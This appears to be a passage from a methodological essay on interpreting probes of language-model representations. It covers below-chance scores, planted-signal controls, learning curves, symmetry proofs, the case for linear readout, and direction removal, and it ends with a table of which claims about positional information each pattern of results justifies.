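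Probes trained and tested on the same layer did best in the middle of the network and fell towards chance in the last layers. The researchers then trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each earlier layer. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 over a range of early layers, so it tended to rank the two word orders the wrong way round there. The weights of probes fitted layer by layer also changed sign around layer 22. The same pattern appeared with a larger set of 1,024 sentences and in two other Greek models.

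Zacharopoulos and colleagues emphasise that the late-layer probe classified 99.3% of the unusual-order sentences as usual-order. This figure is much weaker evidence than the AUROC, because the probe also classified 98.0% of the usual-order sentences as usual-order. Its accuracy was 49.3%, about what a probe would get by always giving the same answer. A general shift in the activations between early and late layers could cause this bias, since adding a constant to every score can change the classifications but not the AUROC.

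The reversal is good evidence that early and late layers represent word order differently. It is less clear that the late layers recode the unusual order as the usual one, as the researchers suggest. Their probes received only four summary numbers for each layer (the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations after the start of the clause), so the change in sign describes these summaries. The researchers also note that linear probes can miss nonlinear representations in the late layers, so the falling scores there don't show that word order is lost.

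A probe can fail for a similar reason when researchers apply it to a later version of the same model. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) trained a probe to read which attribute a prompt had assigned to a named entity. The probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% as the language model was trained with reinforcement learning on code. When the probe was refitted at each stage, accuracy fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the drop came from using an outdated probe.

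A negative $R^2$ is not equivalent to an AUROC below 0.5. A regression that predicts the positions in exactly reversed order, from $N$ down to 1, has an $R^2$ of −3. But a regression that always predicts the same number, one standard deviation from the mean, has an $R^2$ of −1, and its predictions contain no information about position. Kendall's $\tau$ distinguishes the two cases.

Some ways of splitting the data also produce scores below chance when the representations contain no information about the class. Suppose a researcher has 128 sentences, split evenly between two classes, and tests each one with a probe trained on the other 127. The training data then always contain one more sentence from the wrong class than from the right one, so a probe that simply predicts the more common class is wrong every time. Zacharopoulos and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using ten larger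 test groups and balancing the classes within each.

### What would justify "absent"

Position is absent from a representation if no function of it predicts position better than the words alone do. No finite set of failed probes can prove this, but researchers can show that their probes would have detected a position code of a given kind and strength. Selectivity guards against successes that come from the probe itself, so it doesn't help in interpreting failures.

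The first requirement is to try a linear classifier as well as a regression, a quadratic classifier and a pairwise probe, because they can read different kinds of code. A failed MLP doesn't replace these tests. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes work by Ravfogel and colleagues, who removed a property from representations so that one kind of nonlinear predictor could no longer find it, although other kinds still could.

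The test data must also be large enough. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether a probe could identify the output of a short program when the language model itself got it wrong. They had planned for at least 40 wrong answers but got only 7 to 12 per model, and they rightly call the probe's failure underpowered rather than decisive. A probe that fails on all of ten examples could still have a true accuracy as high as 26%, since a probe that accurate would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

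They also had a positive control, a test in which the same method succeeded. When models tracked a variable through a Python program and gave the wrong value, the probe found the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values in the prompt would. This shows the method can work, but not that it would detect a weaker signal in another task.

#### Planting a signal

A more precise control is to add a known position signal to the stored representations and check whether the probe finds it. The simplest version adds

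$$h' = h+a\,z\,u,$$

where $z$ is the token's position rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $a$ sets the strength. If $h$ has no linear relation to position, the best possible linear regression on $h'$ has

$$R^2=\frac{a^2s}{1+a^2s},\qquad s=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$. To plant a signal with an $R^2$ of 0.05, the researcher therefore sets $a^2=0.0526/s$.

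The researcher then repeats the whole procedure, with the same data split, penalty and number of examples, and reports the weakest signal that the probe found. This can be much stronger than one might expect. *Through the Bottleneck* trained its probes on about 10,240 tokens. For an unpenalised regression on the 512-entry representations with normally distributed data, the expected test score for a true $R^2$ of 0.05 is

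$$1-(1-0.05)\left(1+\frac{512}{10{,}240-513}\right)\approx 0.$$

Such a regression would appear to find nothing, although position explains 5% of the variance. On the 128-entry vectors, the expected score would be 0.04.

The planted signal should have the same form as the code the researcher wants to rule out:

- For a circular code, add the sine and cosine of an angle that advances with position, along two random directions.
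- For a code in the length of the vectors, multiply each vector by a factor that changes with position.
- For a code that only a pairwise probe can read, add the same random offset to the positions of all tokens in a sentence before planting them along one direction.

If an MLP detects a straight planted signal but not a circular one of similar strength, its failure on the original vectors is no evidence against a circular code. The planted signals should also have a realistic strength. A signal planted in a direction where the representations barely vary can have a high ideal $R^2$ but a very small variance, so it is best to plant signals in several directions.

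#### Increasing the training data

A learning curve shows how the test score changes as the probe gets more training data. For the regression above, with 512 entries and a true $R^2$ of 0.05, the expected scores are as follows.

| Training tokens | Expected test $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.06 |
| 10,240 | 0.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.045 |

A researcher who stops at 10,240 tokens sees no signal, but the curve is still rising. A null result is more convincing if doubling the data a few times doesn't change it.

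An MLP's score may stay at the baseline for a long time before the MLP learns a complicated code, so a flat learning curve is not enough to show that positional information is absent. Planting a code of that type in the representations shows roughly how much data the MLP needs to learn it.

#### Proving absence by symmetry

The strongest evidence that positional information is absent is a proof that the network can't distinguish the positions. Dufter and colleagues proved this for transformers with no positional encoding and no causal mask, in which each token's representation depends only on its own word and on which other words occur in the text, regardless of their order.

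If the words are drawn at random, so that every order is equally likely, these representations carry no information about position, and no probe can recover it, including a pairwise one. In natural text, the only cues to position are in the words themselves.

The proof must cover exactly the property in question. Suppose an encoder weakens attention according to the unsigned distance between tokens, so it treats tokens three places before and three places after alike. Reversing the text then reverses the order of the outputs. If the text consists of $N$ random tokens, any representation is equally likely to come from position $p$ or position $N+1-p$. The best prediction is therefore always the middle position, and no linear or nonlinear regression can have an $R^2$ above 0. Nor can any pairwise probe put two tokens in the right order more than half the time.

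The symmetry proves that relative order is absent, but it doesn't prove that all positional information is absent. The representation may still encode exactly how far the token is from the nearer end of the text, which over 512 positions would provide 8 of the 9 bits needed to identify the position.

### Whether only linear access matters

The best argument for linear probes is that the rest of the network also reads representations linearly. On this view, if a linear probe can't recover position, later layers can't use it either, and it hardly matters whether the representation encodes position in some other form.

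Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give this argument a formal basis. When an attention head copies information from one token to another, it multiplies the vector by fixed matrices. The last step of a language model is linear too: it computes a score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of the final representation. Suppose one of these linear steps can read a feature $f$ in every context $c$, so that

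$$w^\top h(c)=g(f(c))$$

for some fixed weights $w$ and some function $g$. Any two contexts with the same feature value must then have the same component along $w$, however different their representations are otherwise. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a feature passed on in this way must lie in a subspace that is the same in all contexts.

The theorem is nearly true by definition, because it applies only to features that a linear step can already read. It doesn't show that the network uses only such features.

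The same researchers trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output step with an MLP. The MLP predicted the answer with about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same representations reached only about 20%. The linear probe did well only when the random starting weights led the network to arrange the numbers in a circle. The researchers present this as evidence that a linear readout forces representations into a linear form. But ordinary transformers also have an MLP in every layer, so representations before the last layer don't need to be linear for the network to use them.

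Attention also uses representations nonlinearly to determine which tokens to attend to. Like a bilinear probe, it can use a circular position code that a regression on single tokens misses. Saurez and colleagues explicitly exclude this part of attention from their claim.

One argument for linear probes is that the head itself first takes weighted sums of each vector, which give the sine and cosine of the angle. A linear probe would find both with an $R^2$ of 1, but the researcher has to know to use them as labels instead of the index, as with the colours of the discs in Othello-GPT. The argument is therefore a better reason to try linear probes with many different labels than to draw conclusions from one that failed.

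The argument is most convincing for the last layer, directly before the output step. Lee and colleagues point out that two well-known theoretical results in favour of linear representations apply only to this layer, because they assume that the output step comes next. These results therefore don't justify using linear probes in the middle of the network.

Even at the last layer, a failed linear probe doesn't rule out that position affects the output. If the average representation is the same at every position, so are the average next-token scores, but their spread may still change. Suppose two tokens are possible, and their scores differ by 2 early in the text and by 0.5 later, with each token equally likely to score higher. The model then gives the higher-scoring token a probability of 88% early in the text and 62% later, although no linear probe on the scores can predict position.

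### Removing a direction

Researchers sometimes test whether a network needs a property by removing the direction that a linear probe found. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, they replace each representation with

$$h'=h-(\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w$$

and let the network continue from there. They read a large drop in its performance as evidence that it needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

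Jiang shows that removing one direction from a representation usually leaves the property in it. Jiang trained small transformers and recurrent networks on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the changed representations. In 58 of 60 cases, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's. In one transformer, removing a direction reduced the network's performance on the bracket task by nearly a third, but the new probe was still 100% accurate.

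Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and a probe uses only the first entry. Setting that entry to zero leaves $(0,y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. The network's performance drops sharply if later layers use only the first entry and stays the same if they use only the second. Neither result shows whether the network could do the task without $y$.

Jiang then removed one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until the probes fell to chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit of 100. On the first two tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' above-chance performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The networks therefore relied heavily on representations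 that had seemed unimportant when only one direction was removed.

The larger removal was often incomplete. After 100 of 128 directions were removed from one recurrent network, a new probe still distinguished odd from even with 86% accuracy. In one other network, removing 23 directions brought the probe down to 51.4%, close to chance, but the network performed as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear code at that layer or information stored elsewhere. In either case, the linear probe's failure did not reliably indicate what the network could do.

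For position as a number, there is a better direction to remove than the probe's weights. The weights of an ordinary linear regression are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}c$, where $c=\mathrm{Cov}(h,p)$, and generally point in a different direction from $c$. If one removes the direction of $c$ itself, with $\hat c=c/\lVert c\rVert$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h',p)=c-\hat c\,(\hat c^\top c)=0,$$

so no linear regression can predict position from the changed representations. In the example with two copies, $c$ points along $(1,1)$, and removing it leaves $(0,0)$. This works only for the number used as the label. A linear classifier may still identify the positions, as it can with a circular code, unless one also removes all differences between the average vectors of the positions.

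RoPE and the causal mask act in every layer, so a network can recompute position after a researcher removes it from one layer. If performance doesn't drop, this shows only that the network doesn't need the position code at that layer. It may still need positional information from other layers.

Pink and colleagues found that accuracy dropped after they removed a direction for order. This is good evidence that the models used that direction, but it doesn't show that the layer no longer contained information about order. Refitting the probe after the removal would easily test whether any remained.

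### What each result allows

The table below applies if the researcher has fitted every probe properly and compared it with a word-only baseline. "Low" means at or near that baseline.

| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Pairwise probe | Justified claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About as high | High | Position is linearly accessible at this layer. |
| High | Clearly lower | Any | Position is linearly accessible, and the nonlinear probe is badly fitted. |
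| Regression low, classifier high | High | Any | The positions have different average vectors, but these don't advance steadily in one direction. |
| Regression and classifier low | High | Any | Position is present but not linearly accessible with this label. |
| Low | Low | Linear probe high | The order of tokens in the same text is linearly accessible, but the tested probes can't read the index from one token. |
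| Low | Low | Only bilinear or MLP probe high | Pairs of representations reveal order or distance, but not through a linear score for each token. |
| Reliably below chance after transfer to another layer or dataset | Any | Any | Information is present, but its sign or its relation to the label has changed. |
| Low | Low | Low | These probes didn't find position. |
| Low, but finds planted signals | Low, but finds planted signals | Low, but finds planted signals | The representations probably contain no position code of the planted kinds and strengths. |
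| Low, with a symmetry proof | Low, with a symmetry proof | Low, with a symmetry proof | The property covered by the proof is absent, apart from what the words reveal. |

The result on compressed vectors shows how much the wording matters. A bad summary would be:

> The compressed vector discards positional information, since probe accuracy is near chance.

A better one would be:

We used linear classifiers to predict which of sixteen position bins a token belonged to, using representations from layer 12 of one model with 114 million parameters. Accuracy was 37.2% with the full 512-entry representation and 21.7% with the 128-entry compressed vector, compared with 6.25% by chance. The compressed vector therefore contains some information about position, but a linear classifier recovers less from it than from the full representation. We did not test nonlinear or pairwise probes or compare the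 result with random compression, so we don't know how much positional information is lost or whether the model learned to remove it.
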